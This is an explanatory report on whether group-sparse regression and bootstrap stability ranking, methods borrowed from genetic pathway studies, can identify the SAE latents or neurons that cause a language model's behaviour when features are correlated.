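# Can group-sparse selection and bootstrap stability ranking find the units that cause a model's behaviour when features are correlated?

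## The question, and the terms it needs from genetics and from language models

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output. Researchers often want to find the few internal units that produce a particular behaviour, but a large language model has many thousands of units, and many of them rise and fall together. Statistical geneticists have a similar problem. People's DNA differs at a very large number of points, neighbouring points correlate strongly, and only some of them affect a given disease. *Fast Identification of Biological Pathways Associated with a Quantitative Trait* (Silver and Montana, 2012) proposed fitting a regression that keeps or drops whole groups of genetic variants, refitting it on many random resamples of the data, and ranking the groups by how often the regression keeps them. The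 question is whether the same procedure, run on the units of a language model, would find the ones that cause a behaviour.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) includes an example that shows why this is hard. Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Google's open model Gemma-2-9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation. The logarithm of that probability can serve as the behaviour score, the number that measures the behaviour under study. The layer in question has more than 100,000 candidate units. A statistical method designed for correlated predictors was applied to activity recorded on many prompts, and it selected 39 units as important for this task. Guo and colleagues then switched off two of the 39, one at a time. Switching off the top-ranked unit hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", even though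 it disturbed the model's internal state four times as much as switching off the unit ranked 23rd. Switching off the 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, so that unit had been suppressing the answer. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their overall results, so on its own it shows only that a top-ranked unit can affect the behaviour less than a lower-ranked one.

### The terms from genetics

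A single nucleotide polymorphism, or SNP, is a position in the genome where people differ by one letter of DNA. Everyone has two copies of most chromosomes, so a SNP enters a regression as the number of copies a person has of the rarer letter (zero, one or two). *Single Nucleotide Polymorphisms (SNPs)*, a glossary page from the US National Human Genome Research Institute, describes SNPs as markers that researchers use to find where to look in more detail for a genetic cause.

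SNPs can act as markers because of linkage disequilibrium (LD), the correlation between them. Stretches of chromosome pass from parent to child in one piece unless they are broken up by recombination, the shuffling that occurs as egg and sperm cells form. LD is therefore typically high between close neighbours, though according to the MR Dictionary, a University of Bristol glossary, population history can also create it over long distances and even between chromosomes. If one SNP affects a disease and the forty SNPs around it do not, all forty can still be associated with the disease. According to the review *Translation of genome-wide association study*, the signals in such studies typically come from a SNP in LD with the causal variant, and not necessarily from the causal variant itself. A variant that is correlated with a cause but has no effect of its own is called a proxy.

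A quantitative trait is a characteristic measured as a number, such as blood pressure, rather than as a yes or no, such as a diagnosis. A pathway is a set of genes that act together in some process of the cell, as recorded in a curated database. Silver, Janousova and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of gene pathways implicated in Alzheimer's disease using longitudinal imaging phenotypes*, took their pathways from one such database, KEGG. They assigned each SNP to any gene within 10,000 DNA letters of it, and then to every pathway containing that gene. This gave them 185 pathways covering about 66,000 SNPs. The pathways ranged in size from 57 to 5,111 SNPs, and the average SNP belonged to 2.65 pathways.

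In Silver and Montana's model, a pathway is causal if it contains at least one SNP that influences the trait. This is a fairly weak sense of "causal", because one causal SNP that sits in five overlapping pathways makes all five causal, including any that are otherwise irrelevant to the trait.

### The terms from language models

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A neuron is one of these numbers, computed inside a layer. Individual neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader, so a neuron often doesn't stand for one recognisable thing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives this property, called polysemanticity, as the reason researchers looked for other units.

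The most common replacement comes from a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. For an activation vector $h$ it computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that leaves most entries of $z$ at zero and $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction of $h$. Training pushes $\hat{h}$ close to $h$ and, in the standard version, adds a penalty on the size of $z$ so that few entries are active at once. Each entry of $z$ is a latent. It has an activation on every token, usually zero, and a fixed direction (one column of $W_{dec}$) that it adds to the reconstruction in proportion to that activation. From here on, "unit" means a neuron or a latent.

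Latents fire together for much the same reasons words appear together. On a text about Istanbul, one latent might respond to Turkey, another to cities and a third to foreign place names. The model could be using any of them, or none, to pick the next word. An SAE can also learn several latents for nearly the same thing, and Barez and colleagues note that these near-duplicates tend to activate together.

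### Regression and the lasso

Linear regression predicts a score as a weighted sum of predictors and chooses the weights, or coefficients, that minimize the sum of squared errors. With many predictors, this method has two problems, and Silver and colleagues faced both. First, when predictors outnumber observations, no unique best set of coefficients exists, and they had 66,000 SNPs but only 253 people. Second, even with enough people, near-duplicate predictors make the coefficients vary widely from sample to sample.

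The lasso is a regression with a price on coefficients. It minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \Big(y_i - \sum_j x_{ij}\beta_j\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|$$

where $y_i$ is the score of observation $i$, $x_{ij}$ the value of predictor $j$ for it, $\beta_j$ the coefficient and $\lambda$ the price. Because the price applies from the very first sliver of coefficient, a predictor that does not reduce the error fast enough gets a coefficient of exactly zero and drops out. (The standard SAE penalty has the same absolute-value form. It acts on the latents' activations, however, while the lasso acts on regression coefficients.)

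Suppose we have three latents and a behaviour score, centred and scaled so that only their correlations matter. Latent 1 drives the score and correlates with it at 0.80. Latent 2 has no effect on the score, but it correlates with latent 1 at 0.90 and therefore with the score at 0.72. Latent 3 is unrelated to the other two and correlates with the score at 0.10 by chance. Ordinary regression gives coefficients of 0.8, 0 and 0.1, so it keeps latent 3 even though that correlation is accidental. With the lasso penalty $\lambda$ set to 0.2, latent 3 drops out because 0.10 is less than the penalty. Latent 1 stays, and its coefficient shrinks to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The unexplained part of the score then has a covariance with latent 2 of 0.72 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.18, which is also below the penalty, so latent 2 drops out and the lasso correctly selects only latent 1.

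Latent 1 wins only narrowly. In another small sample of prompts, noise could put latent 2 ahead, at 0.80 against 0.72 for latent 1. By the same arithmetic, the lasso would then keep latent 2 at 0.6 and drop latent 1, the one that matters. The formula cannot distinguish a cause from a predictor that is well correlated with it. Silver and Montana's regression applies the penalty to a whole group's coefficients together, which moves the competition from single predictors to groups but does not remove it.

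The translation from genetics to language models is then easy to write down.

| Genetics | Language model | Role in the regression |
|---|---|---|
| SNP | latent (or neuron) | one predictor |
| pathway | group of latents | predictors kept or dropped together |
| quantitative trait | behaviour score | the number to predict |
| person | prompt | one observation |
| linkage disequilibrium | co-activation | correlation between predictors |

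The analogy between SNPs and latents is inexact in places. A person has one count for each SNP, but a latent has a separate activation on every token of a prompt, and the analyst has to reduce these to one number. Guo and colleagues point out that a regression that reads only the last token predicts no effect from removing a latent that never fires there, even if the latent affects the output by firing five words earlier.

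Prompts are also much easier to obtain than human participants. Guo and colleagues used 7,063 prompts just to select candidates, while the Alzheimer's study had 253 patients and volunteers. A shortage of observations should therefore be much less of a problem in a model study, though 7,063 is still far fewer than 100,000 latents. The danger of mixing populations applies fully to model studies. Silver and colleagues restricted their study to people of European ancestry and screened them for hidden subpopulations, because a SNP that only marks ancestry will correlate with any trait that differs between ancestries. Guo and colleagues compare prompts only with others that share the same task, answer and length. When they pooled all the prompts within a task, most of the typical regression coefficient reflected differences between answers and lengths.

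### What it means for a unit to cause a behaviour

In this report, a unit causes a behaviour if setting its activation to a different value changes the behaviour score while the prompt stays the same and the rest of the model runs as usual. Setting the activation in this way is called an intervention. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as its example. If some activations in a layer differ between prompts that a model refuses and prompts that it answers, a researcher may conclude that refusal can be predicted from that layer. To conclude that the activations affect refusal, the researcher has to change them and observe what the model does, because the same correlation could arise if an earlier layer drove both the activations and the refusal.

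The most common intervention is ablation, which replaces a unit's activation with a reference value. For a latent the clean way to do this is to leave the original activation vector in place and change only that latent's share of it:

$$h' = h + W_{dec}(z' - z)$$

where $z'$ equals $z$ except in the entry under test. The tempting alternative is to swap $h$ for an edited reconstruction. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey of 138 studies, explain that this also throws away whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so the measured effect mixes the latent's contribution with the SAE's own error.

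The reference value needs as much care as the formula. Zero is the simplest choice, but it is arbitrary and can push the model into a state that it never enters on real text. The usual alternatives are the unit's average over some set of prompts, or its value on a different prompt. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that these replacements delete only the information that varies across the prompts and preserve whatever is constant. So a unit that is equally active on every prompt can look essential under zero ablation and inert under mean ablation. A claim that a unit is causal is therefore incomplete without the replacement value, the prompts and the score.

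Even a clean intervention can mislead about mechanism. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from earlier work by Makelov and others, in which researchers patched activations along a direction with two components. One component correlated with the concept but had no connection to the output, and the other could change the output but was normally inactive. Patching carried the signal from the first into the second and changed the model's answer. The direction was therefore causal in the sense defined above, even though it played no part in how the model reached its answer without the intervention. The definition still suits the question because it is testable and the regression is not meant to establish anything more specific.

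Interventions can test whether a unit is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. A unit is necessary if removing it removes the behaviour, and sufficient if keeping only that unit, with the others replaced, preserves the behaviour. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses two toy circuits to show that neither property implies the other. In the first, a third unit fires only if two earlier units are both on. Removing either earlier unit breaks the behaviour, so each is necessary, but restoring only one does not bring the behaviour back, so neither is sufficient. In the second, the third unit fires if at least one of the two earlier units is on. Either is sufficient, but removing only one changes nothing, so a researcher who ablates units one at a time would report that neither matters.

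The second toy circuit has counterparts in language models, which contain attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that do little until another head fails and then take over part of its job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the ablation revealed only the remaining 30%. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives, for an idealised model with several redundant carriers of one signal, that inserting the signal through any one carrier flips the decision but removing any one does not. If such redundancy is common among latents, testing them one at a time will miss causes, which is a fair argument for selecting and testing them in groups.

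Predicting a label is a weaker property than either. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses "real" in its title, but it applies a statistical selection method to find SAE latents that carry information relevant to predicting a label. A latent can pass that test and have no effect on anything the model does.

### Where the two fields part ways

A person's genome is fixed at conception, so a geneticist cannot change one SNP in a study participant to see what happens to the trait. In a language model, an experimenter can set a unit to any value and repeat the test on the same prompt as often as needed. Geneticists developed elaborate statistics for finding the genes behind a trait largely because they cannot run this kind of direct experiment, so anyone who applies those statistics to a language model has to explain why direct experiments are not enough. The most likely reason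 is that testing 100,000 latents, alone and in combination, would take too many runs.

A correlation between a latent and a behaviour score is weaker evidence of a cause than a correlation between a SNP and a trait. People inherit genetic variants at random, so the variants are largely independent of how people live, and a disease cannot alter them. *Mendelian randomisation for psychiatry* likens this to a natural experiment. LD makes it hard to tell which variant in a neighbourhood is responsible, but an association between a stretch of DNA and a trait is still decent evidence that something in that stretch affects the trait. Latents are not assigned at random. The text of the prompt determines both their activations and the behaviour, so everything that tracks the prompt's topic will correlate with everything else that does.

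The other difference is that a SNP exists whether or not anyone looks for it, while a latent is the product of a training run. Two laboratories that measure the same position in the same person are measuring the same thing, but Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that some latents have no counterpart when researchers repeat the run from a different random start.

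Three properties need to be tested in turn. A unit is predictive if its activation helps to forecast the behaviour score. It is stably selected if the regression keeps selecting it when the sample of prompts changes. It is causal if setting its activation changes the score. A unit can have some of these properties without the others. In the three-latent example, if latent 1 were in an unrecorded layer, the lasso would select latent 2 in nearly every resample, so latent 2 would be predictive and stably selected but not causal. If both were recorded, latent 1 could lose its place to latent 2 in many resamples and look unstable despite being the cause. A latent with the same activation on every prompt cannot predict the score, though setting it to zero might destroy the behaviour.

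## How the overlapping group lasso selects groups

The ordinary lasso charges for every coefficient separately. The group lasso charges for each group's coefficients together. Suppose the predictors fall into $L$ groups, with $X_l$ holding the columns of group $l$ and $\beta_l$ its coefficients. Silver and Montana minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \Big(y_i - \sum_j x_{ij}\beta_j\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_l w_l \|\beta_l\|_2$$

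The first term is half the squared error, as in the lasso. In the second term, $\|\beta_l\|_2$ is the Euclidean norm of the group's coefficients, the square root of the sum of their squares. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty across all groups, and the weight $w_l$ raises or lowers the penalty on group $l$ relative to the others. If every group has one member, the norm is an absolute value and the formula becomes the lasso.

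The norm keeps or drops groups whole because a small coefficient raises it much more in a group whose coefficients are all zero than in a group that already has a large one. In an all-zero group, giving any member a coefficient of 0.01 raises the norm by 0.01. In a group where one coefficient is already 0.6, giving a second member 0.01 raises the norm from 0.6 to about 0.60008, an increase roughly 120 times smaller. As Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010) point out in *A note on the group lasso and a sparse group lasso*, every member of a selected group therefore gets a nonzero coefficient, including members that contribute nothing.

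### The entry rule

Write $y$ for the column of scores, and let $r_l = y - \sum_{m \neq l} X_m\beta_m$ be the part of it that the other groups leave unexplained. Now move group $l$'s coefficients a tiny distance $t$ away from zero. The error term falls by at most about $t\,\|X_l^T r_l\|_2$, and it falls by that much when the coefficients are proportional to the members' covariances with $r_l$. The penalty rises by $t\lambda w_l$. If the rise is at least as big as the fall, no small step is worth taking, and because the objective is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate dips) no large step is either. Group $l$ therefore stays out as long as

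$$\|X_l^T r_l\|_2 \le \lambda w_l$$

The left side is the group's score, which is the square root of the sum of its members' squared covariances with the unexplained part.

In an invented example, two groups each contain four latents, all eight latents are uncorrelated with one another, and both groups have weight 1. In group A, every latent correlates with the behaviour score at 0.4. In group B, one latent correlates at 0.5 and the other three at 0.1. Group A scores $\sqrt{4 \times 0.16} = 0.8$ and group B scores $\sqrt{0.25 + 0.03} \approx 0.53$. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the group lasso selects group A, gives each of its latents a coefficient of 0.1, and leaves out group B. The lasso with $\lambda = 0.45$ instead keeps only B's strongest latent. The group lasso favours evidence that is spread over a group, which helps if the behaviour depends a little on many members and hurts if it depends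 a lot on one.

When the groups are correlated, the order in which they enter matters more, because $r_l$ changes as other groups enter. Silver and Montana solve the problem by block coordinate descent. The algorithm visits each group in turn, computes the residual left by the other groups, applies the entry rule, and refits the group's coefficients if it passes. It repeats this cycle until nothing changes. At a high enough $\lambda$, no group passes. As $\lambda$ decreases, the group with the largest $\|X_l^T y\|_2 / w_l$ enters first.

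### Predictors that belong to several groups

So far every predictor has belonged to one group, but a SNP can belong to several gene pathways. Silver and Montana's simulations used 8,078 SNPs from chromosome 1, mapped to 551 pathways. More than 80% of the SNPs belonged to more than one pathway, about 20% to ten or more, and 2% to sixty or more.

This formula doesn't work as intended when groups overlap. With three predictors and the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}, predictor 2 has a single coefficient that appears in both groups' norms. If that coefficient is nonzero, both norms are nonzero, so selecting predictor 2 selects both groups whether or not predictors 1 and 3 matter. If the regression instead sets {1, 2} to zero, it removes predictor 2 from both groups, and only predictor 3 can remain in {2, 3}. Jacob, Obozinski and Vert (2009) explain in *Group Lasso with Overlap and Graph Lasso* that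 the predictors that survive are typically those that belong to no dropped group. Someone looking for causal pathways instead wants the surviving predictors to be the members of the selected groups.

Their solution is to give every group its own copy of each predictor it contains. The data matrix becomes

$$X^* = [X_1, X_2, \ldots, X_L]$$

and each copy has its own coefficient. The effect of predictor 2 is now the sum of two coefficients, one for its copy in {1, 2} and one for its copy in {2, 3}. Dropping {1, 2} zeroes only the first copy, so predictor 2 can still enter through {2, 3}. The groups no longer overlap in the enlarged matrix, so the entry rule and the algorithm apply unchanged, and the surviving predictors form a union of selected groups.

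Jacob and colleagues tested the overlapping group lasso on simulated data with 82 predictors in ten groups of ten, where each group shared two predictors with the next. Groups 4 and 5 held all the predictors that mattered. With 50 observations, the method recovered exactly the right predictors in up to 92% of the runs, depending on $\lambda$. The lasso never did so with fewer than 100 observations. The test favoured the overlapping group lasso because the true predictors were exactly the union of two of the supplied groups, which would rarely be the case with real pathways or latents.

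Duplication makes the matrix much larger. Silver and Montana's 8,078 SNPs became 66,085 columns, and their genome-wide data came to about 647,000. They kept this manageable mainly by fitting only the groups that pass the entry rule at the start and checking the rest afterwards. Together with two other shortcuts, this cut a genome-wide fit on 743 people from 6,430 seconds to 30. The method can therefore handle a dictionary of 100,000 latents, at least when the fit selects only about ten groups, as theirs did.

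### Which group gets the credit

Two copies of one column are perfectly correlated, and this causes a new problem. Suppose predictor 2 is the only one that matters and its total coefficient should be 0.6. The regression can give all 0.6 to the copy in {1, 2}, or all of it to the copy in {2, 3}, or any share $\gamma$ to one and the remainder to the other. The predictions are identical. With equal weights $w$ the penalty is

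$$\lambda w\big(0.6\gamma + 0.6(1-\gamma)\big) = 0.6\,\lambda w$$

so that is identical too. The objective has no preference between selecting {1, 2}, selecting {2, 3} and selecting both. In practice the answer depends on where the algorithm starts and which group it visits first.

Obozinski, Jacob and Vert (2011) prove this result in *Group Lasso with Overlaps* and regard it as a somewhat unusual case, since it requires that nothing outside the overlap matters. But they also show that the ambiguity can persist when every predictor matters. Suppose there are four predictors, each with a coefficient of 1, and the groups are {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 4} and {3, 4}. The penalty is $2\sqrt{2}\,\lambda w$ for selecting {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and the same for selecting {1, 3} and {2, 4}. These two selections explain the data equally well but have no group in common. Obozinski and colleagues conclude that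 for a general collection of groups, a unique answer is the exception.

Even when the solution is unique, it may reflect noise. In the example with two groups, the solution becomes unique once predictors 1 and 3 have nonzero coefficients, and predictor 2's coefficient is then divided between the groups in proportion to the sizes of those coefficients. If predictor 1 has a coefficient of 0.01 and predictor 3 has 0.03, a quarter of predictor 2's coefficient goes to {1, 2} and three quarters to {2, 3}. If the 0.01 and the 0.03 are noise, the ranking of the two groups is also noise, and a different sample of people or prompts could reverse it.

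Whether this is an error depends on how a causal group is defined. If a pathway is causal whenever it contains a causal SNP, both groups are correct and the regression has at worst missed one. The problem is bigger for a researcher who wants to identify the process behind a trait, or the concept behind a model's answer, because the data in the overlap can't distinguish between the two groups.

### Selecting members inside a group

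A selected group may have thousands of members and only one that matters. The sparse group lasso deals with this by charging for single coefficients as well as for groups. Silver, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Pathways-driven Sparse Regression Identifies Pathways and Genes Associated with High-density Lipoprotein Cholesterol*, adopted it in place of the plain group lasso:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \Big(y_i - \sum_j x_{ij}\beta_j\Big)^2 + (1-\alpha)\lambda \sum_{l} w_l\|\beta_l\|_2 + \alpha\lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|$$

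The mixing parameter $\alpha$ divides the penalty between groups and their individual members. The method is the group lasso at $\alpha = 0$ and the lasso at $\alpha = 1$, where the groups have no effect. Current software, such as the R package *sparsegl* (2022), uses the same mixture.

The entry rule now first subtracts $\alpha\lambda$ from the size of each group member's covariance with the unexplained part, and sets any negative result to zero. The group enters if the norm of the resulting values exceeds $(1-\alpha)\lambda w_l$. Within a selected group, a member gets a nonzero coefficient only if the size of its covariance with the part left unexplained by all the other predictors exceeds $\alpha\lambda$.

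With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the rule selects both group A and group B. All four latents in A get a coefficient of 0.1. In B, only the strongest latent gets a nonzero coefficient, and the three weak ones drop out. The plain group lasso would keep all eight latents at the same $\lambda$.

The value of $\alpha$ also affects which group comes in first. Lowering $\lambda$ from a high value gives these entry points for the two groups:

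| $\alpha$ | Group A (four latents at 0.4) enters at $\lambda$ = | Group B (one at 0.5, three at 0.1) enters at $\lambda$ = |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Above $\alpha = 0.6$ the order reverses. Which group is most strongly associated with the behaviour therefore depends on $\alpha$, and the data give only limited help in choosing it. Obster and Heumann (2022), in *Sparse-group boosting*, suggest cross-validation, which chooses the $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ that best predict held-out data. This optimises prediction, which is different from finding causes. *A Sparse-Group Pliable Lasso* (2026), which studies a related model, reports that both prediction and recovery of the true predictors improved steadily as $\alpha$ rose in its simulation. It still uses 0.5 elsewhere as a neutral default that gives the two penalties equal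 weight.

In a simulation, Silver, Chen and colleagues compared the sparse group lasso, with $\alpha = 0.8$, to a lasso tuned to select the same number of SNPs. They generated 2,500 independent SNPs for 400 people, divided the SNPs equally among 50 non-overlapping pathways, and made five SNPs causal. When all five were in one pathway and their effects were large enough, the sparse group lasso found more of them than the lasso did. It usually found either all five or none, depending on whether it picked the right pathway. When the five were scattered at random, it did poorly, because one causal SNP is rarely enough for its pathway to pass the entry rule. The method therefore relies on causes clustering in the groups supplied, and using the wrong groups is worse than using none.

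### Groups that enter too easily

Even if the behaviour score is pure noise, every predictor has some small chance covariance with it. A group's score is the square root of the sum of its members' squared covariances, so under pure noise it grows roughly as the square root of the number of members. With equal weights, a group of 400 would score about four times as high as a group of 25 and would nearly always enter first. Yuan and Lin, who introduced the group lasso in 2006, proposed the weight $w_l = \sqrt{S_l}$, where $S_l$ is the number of members, to cancel this advantage.

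The square-root weight doesn't cancel the effect of correlation inside a group. After division by $\sqrt{100}$, a group of 100 uncorrelated predictors and a group of 100 identical ones have the same average squared score under noise. But the uncorrelated group's score combines 100 independent chance correlations with the noise, which average out, so it hardly varies. In the identical group, all 100 correlations are the same, so the score varies widely. The group with the highest score is selected first, so a more variable score is an advantage when there are many groups. One group of identical predictors among 49 uncorrelated groups of the same size would enter first in about a quarter of noise datasets, compared with 2% if all 50 groups had an equal chance. Obster and Heumann make the same point about boosting, which builds a model by adding predictors in small steps. They note that matching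 two candidates on their average fit to noise leaves a selection bias if the spread differs.

The weights also matter when groups overlap. Obozinski and colleagues show that if one group lies entirely inside another and the smaller group's weight is at least as large, the smaller group never enters without the larger. With square-root weights, the larger groups become redundant if every predictor is also supplied as its own group. They suggest weights that grow more slowly with size than the square root, but they also prove that for some collections of groups, no fixed weights allow the regression to return every union of groups exactly. This is a practical concern when grouping latents by hierarchical clustering, because small clusters sit inside bigger ones.

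Silver and Montana considered correcting the square-root weight for LD but decided against it. The bias depends on how the correlation is distributed within a pathway, which depends on the number and sizes of its genes, and there might be other, unknown sources of bias. So they measured the bias and adjusted the weights until it was nearly gone, without modelling its sources.

The procedure starts from the square-root weights. It shuffles the trait values among the people, which destroys any link between SNPs and trait but leaves the correlations among SNPs intact. It then lowers $\lambda$ until one pathway enters and records which one. Many repetitions give $\Pi^*_l$, the share of shuffles in which pathway $l$ comes first. Without bias every pathway would have a share of $1/L$. Writing $d_l = \Pi^*_l - 1/L$ for the difference, each round updates the weights by

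$$w_l \leftarrow w_l\left[1 + \mathrm{sign}(d_l)\,(1-\eta)\,L^2 d_l^2\right]$$

where $\eta$ is a number just below 1 that limits the size of the steps. Silver and Montana used 0.98. A pathway that never comes first then has its weight cut by 2%, which makes entry a little easier, while one that comes first five times too often has its weight raised by 32%. The next round measures the shares again with the new weights.

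To follow progress they used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D = \sum_l \Pi^*_l \log\frac{\Pi^*_l}{1/L}$$

$D$ is zero when all pathways come first equally often. On the 551 chromosome 1 pathways, it was 2.24 with square-root weights and 0.12 after ten rounds of adjusting the weights, with 40,000 fits per round. The responses in this run were drawn at random from a normal distribution instead of being shuffled from real ones, since the traits were simulated anyway. If the logarithm is natural, $D$ would be 2.24 if only 59 of the 551 pathways ever came first under noise, all equally often, and 0.12 corresponds to about 489 pathways. The square-root weights alone therefore left a very large bias. The new weights also ranked causal pathways considerably better in later simulations.

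The calibration equalises each pathway's chance of being selected first, but the actual analysis selects several pathways at once. Silver and Montana assume that the same weights work for both, because estimating the joint probabilities would take too much computing. The calibration also doesn't correct bias among the SNPs within a pathway. Shuffling removes every association with the trait, so the weights protect only against selection by chance. They don't protect against selecting a group full of proxies, because its correlation with the score is real.

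The adaptive group lasso in *Consistent group selection in high-dimensional linear regression* (2010) has a similar name but works quite differently. It fits the real data once, then lowers the penalty on groups that received large coefficients and raises it on the rest. This is meant to stop the group lasso from selecting too many groups, but it would tend to reinforce a bias in the first fit, whereas Silver and Montana's weights are meant to remove that bias.

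### Fitting the groups together or one at a time

In everything above, a group is selected only if it explains something that the other groups leave unexplained, which can be difficult when groups overlap. Suppose two pathways contain the same causal SNPs. Once the algorithm fits one pathway and subtracts its effect, little remains for the other to explain, so the other is not selected. If the other pathway also has a weaker causal SNP of its own, whether it meets the entry rule depends almost entirely on that SNP's effect.

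In the published version of their study, Silver, Chen and colleagues (2013) decided that this was the wrong behaviour for genetics. They expected several pathways to influence a trait at once, and expected those pathways to overlap because they share "hub" genes. Their revised algorithm tests each pathway against the trait itself, replacing $r_l$ by $y$ in the entry rule:

$$\|S(X_l^T y, \alpha\lambda)\|_2 > (1-\alpha)\lambda w_l$$

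where $S$ stands for the subtraction of $\alpha\lambda$ described above. Each pathway is now a separate regression. No pathway can take credit away from another, the tie between copies of a shared SNP disappears because every pathway that holds it gets full credit, and the enlarged matrix is no longer necessary.

They compared joint and separate fitting in a simulation with 50 pathways of 30 SNPs, each sharing ten SNPs with each of its neighbours. They did 2,000 runs at each of six effect sizes, drawing ten causal SNPs from two adjacent pathways in each run. Both algorithms selected the same number of pathways on average, from about 5.8 at the smallest effect size to 3.2 at the largest. When effects were very small, neither did better than chance. Once effects were big enough to detect, separate fitting more often had the higher power (the share of causal pathways found) and more often had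 the lower rate of false pathways. The gap narrowed at the largest effects, where joint fitting could also find both causal pathways.

The results for single SNPs were more mixed. With small effects, in the few runs that selected the right pathways, joint fitting tended to find more of the causal SNPs but also selected more false ones. Silver, Chen and colleagues attribute the false ones to the subtraction step. Once one pathway has accounted for the effects of the shared causal SNPs, the regression selects spuriously associated SNPs in the neighbouring pathway. With larger effects, separate fitting also found more of the causal SNPs.

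Removing competition reduced false selections, but this result is weaker than it looks. Both algorithms selected the same number of pathways on average, so finding more true ones meant selecting fewer false ones. Neither had a low false-positive rate. At most two pathways were causal in any run, so on average at least one selected pathway was false at the largest effect size and almost four were at the smallest. The comparison also counts only the runs in which one algorithm did better, not how much better it did. Most importantly for language models, the simulated SNPs were independent, so there were no proxies that separate fitting could select by mistake.

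The three latents from the earlier example show what happens when groups are correlated. If latent 1 (the cause) and latent 2 (its proxy) are each the only member of their group, with $\lambda = 0.2$, $\alpha = 0$ and weights of 1, joint fitting selects latent 1's group and, like the lasso, leaves out latent 2. Separate fitting also selects latent 2's group, because latent 2's full correlation with the score, 0.72, exceeds the penalty of 0.2. A separate fit cannot detect that one group's association with the score comes from its correlation with another group. However, if noise in a small sample swaps the two correlations, so that latent 2 has 0.80 and latent 1 has 0.72, joint fitting selects the proxy's group and drops the causal one, while separate fitting keeps both.

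So when groups are correlated, joint fitting tends to miss causal groups, while separate fitting tends to select false ones. In genetics, false selections take a lot of work to rule out, because checking a pathway requires new cohorts or laboratory work. In a language model, a researcher can identify a false selection fairly easily by intervening on the group, but won't run that test on a causal group that was never selected. This favours separate fitting as a first screen, as long as it selects few enough groups to test. It may select too many when nearly all the latents track the topic of the prompt.

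## How resampling turns selections into a ranking, and when an error bound applies

The regression may select different groups when it is fitted to a slightly different sample of people or prompts. Silver and Montana therefore fit it 100 times, each time on a random sample half the size of the study. In each sample, they lower $\lambda$ until the regression selects at least a chosen minimum number of pathways. A pathway's selection frequency is the share of the 100 samples in which the regression selects it. They rank the pathways by this frequency and leave those that are never selected unranked.

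Silver and Montana describe $\lambda$ as fixed, but their search gives it a different value in each sample, while the number of selected pathways stays roughly constant. That number has to be large enough for each causal pathway to be selected in most samples. Since nobody knows how many causal pathways there are, they set the limit based on computing time.

According to the review *State-of-the-art in selection of variables and functional forms in multivariable analysis* (2019), statisticians have used selection frequencies since the mid-1980s, before the pathway studies, reasoning that a predictor with a strong effect will be selected in nearly every resample, while others are selected by chance. Meinshausen and Bühlmann turned this practice into a method with an error guarantee in *Stability Selection* (2008). In one test, they used 115 samples of a bacterium, with vitamin production and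 the activity of 4,088 genes measured in each. They left six genes intact and shuffled the rest across the samples, so that only the six could carry real information. A lasso with $\lambda$ chosen by cross-validation selected 14 of the shuffled genes. Three of the six intact genes stood out from the shuffled ones when they plotted coefficients against $\lambda$, and at least four did when they plotted selection frequencies. However, the shuffling also broke the correlations between the six intact genes and all the others, so no shuffled gene could act as a proxy for an intact one.

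### Sampling with and without replacement

Silver and Montana draw each sample with replacement, a form of bootstrap, so one person can appear several times and another not at all. In a study of 743 people, a sample of 371 draws includes only about 292 different people. In the 2013 cholesterol study, Silver and colleagues instead drew without replacement, which is called subsampling, and kept the penalties the same in every subsample.

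Using subsamples instead of bootstrap samples makes little difference to the selection frequencies. Meinshausen and Bühlmann use subsamples of half the data because these behave most like ordinary bootstrap samples, and Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, found that the two give very similar estimates. But the choice greatly affects what can be proved. If the observations are independent and the dataset is split into two halves, the selections made from each half are independent too. Two bootstrap samples nearly always share observations, so most of Shah and Samworth's theory does not cover the bootstrap.

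*Model-Consistent Sparse Estimation through the Bootstrap* (2009) proves that keeping only the predictors the lasso selects in every bootstrap sample recovers the right set with a probability that approaches one as the data grow. This supports the method when there is enough data, but it doesn't give an expected number of errors for a study of 743 people.

Under either scheme, a predictor's selection frequency estimates how likely the procedure is to select it from a fresh sample of the same size as the resamples. With 100 subsamples, a frequency near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.05 from the random draws alone, so a lead of a few percentage points is weak evidence of a real difference. Drawing more subsamples reduces this noise but not the noise in the data, because all the subsamples come from the same people or prompts, and a chance correlation in the full dataset turns up again in most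 of them.

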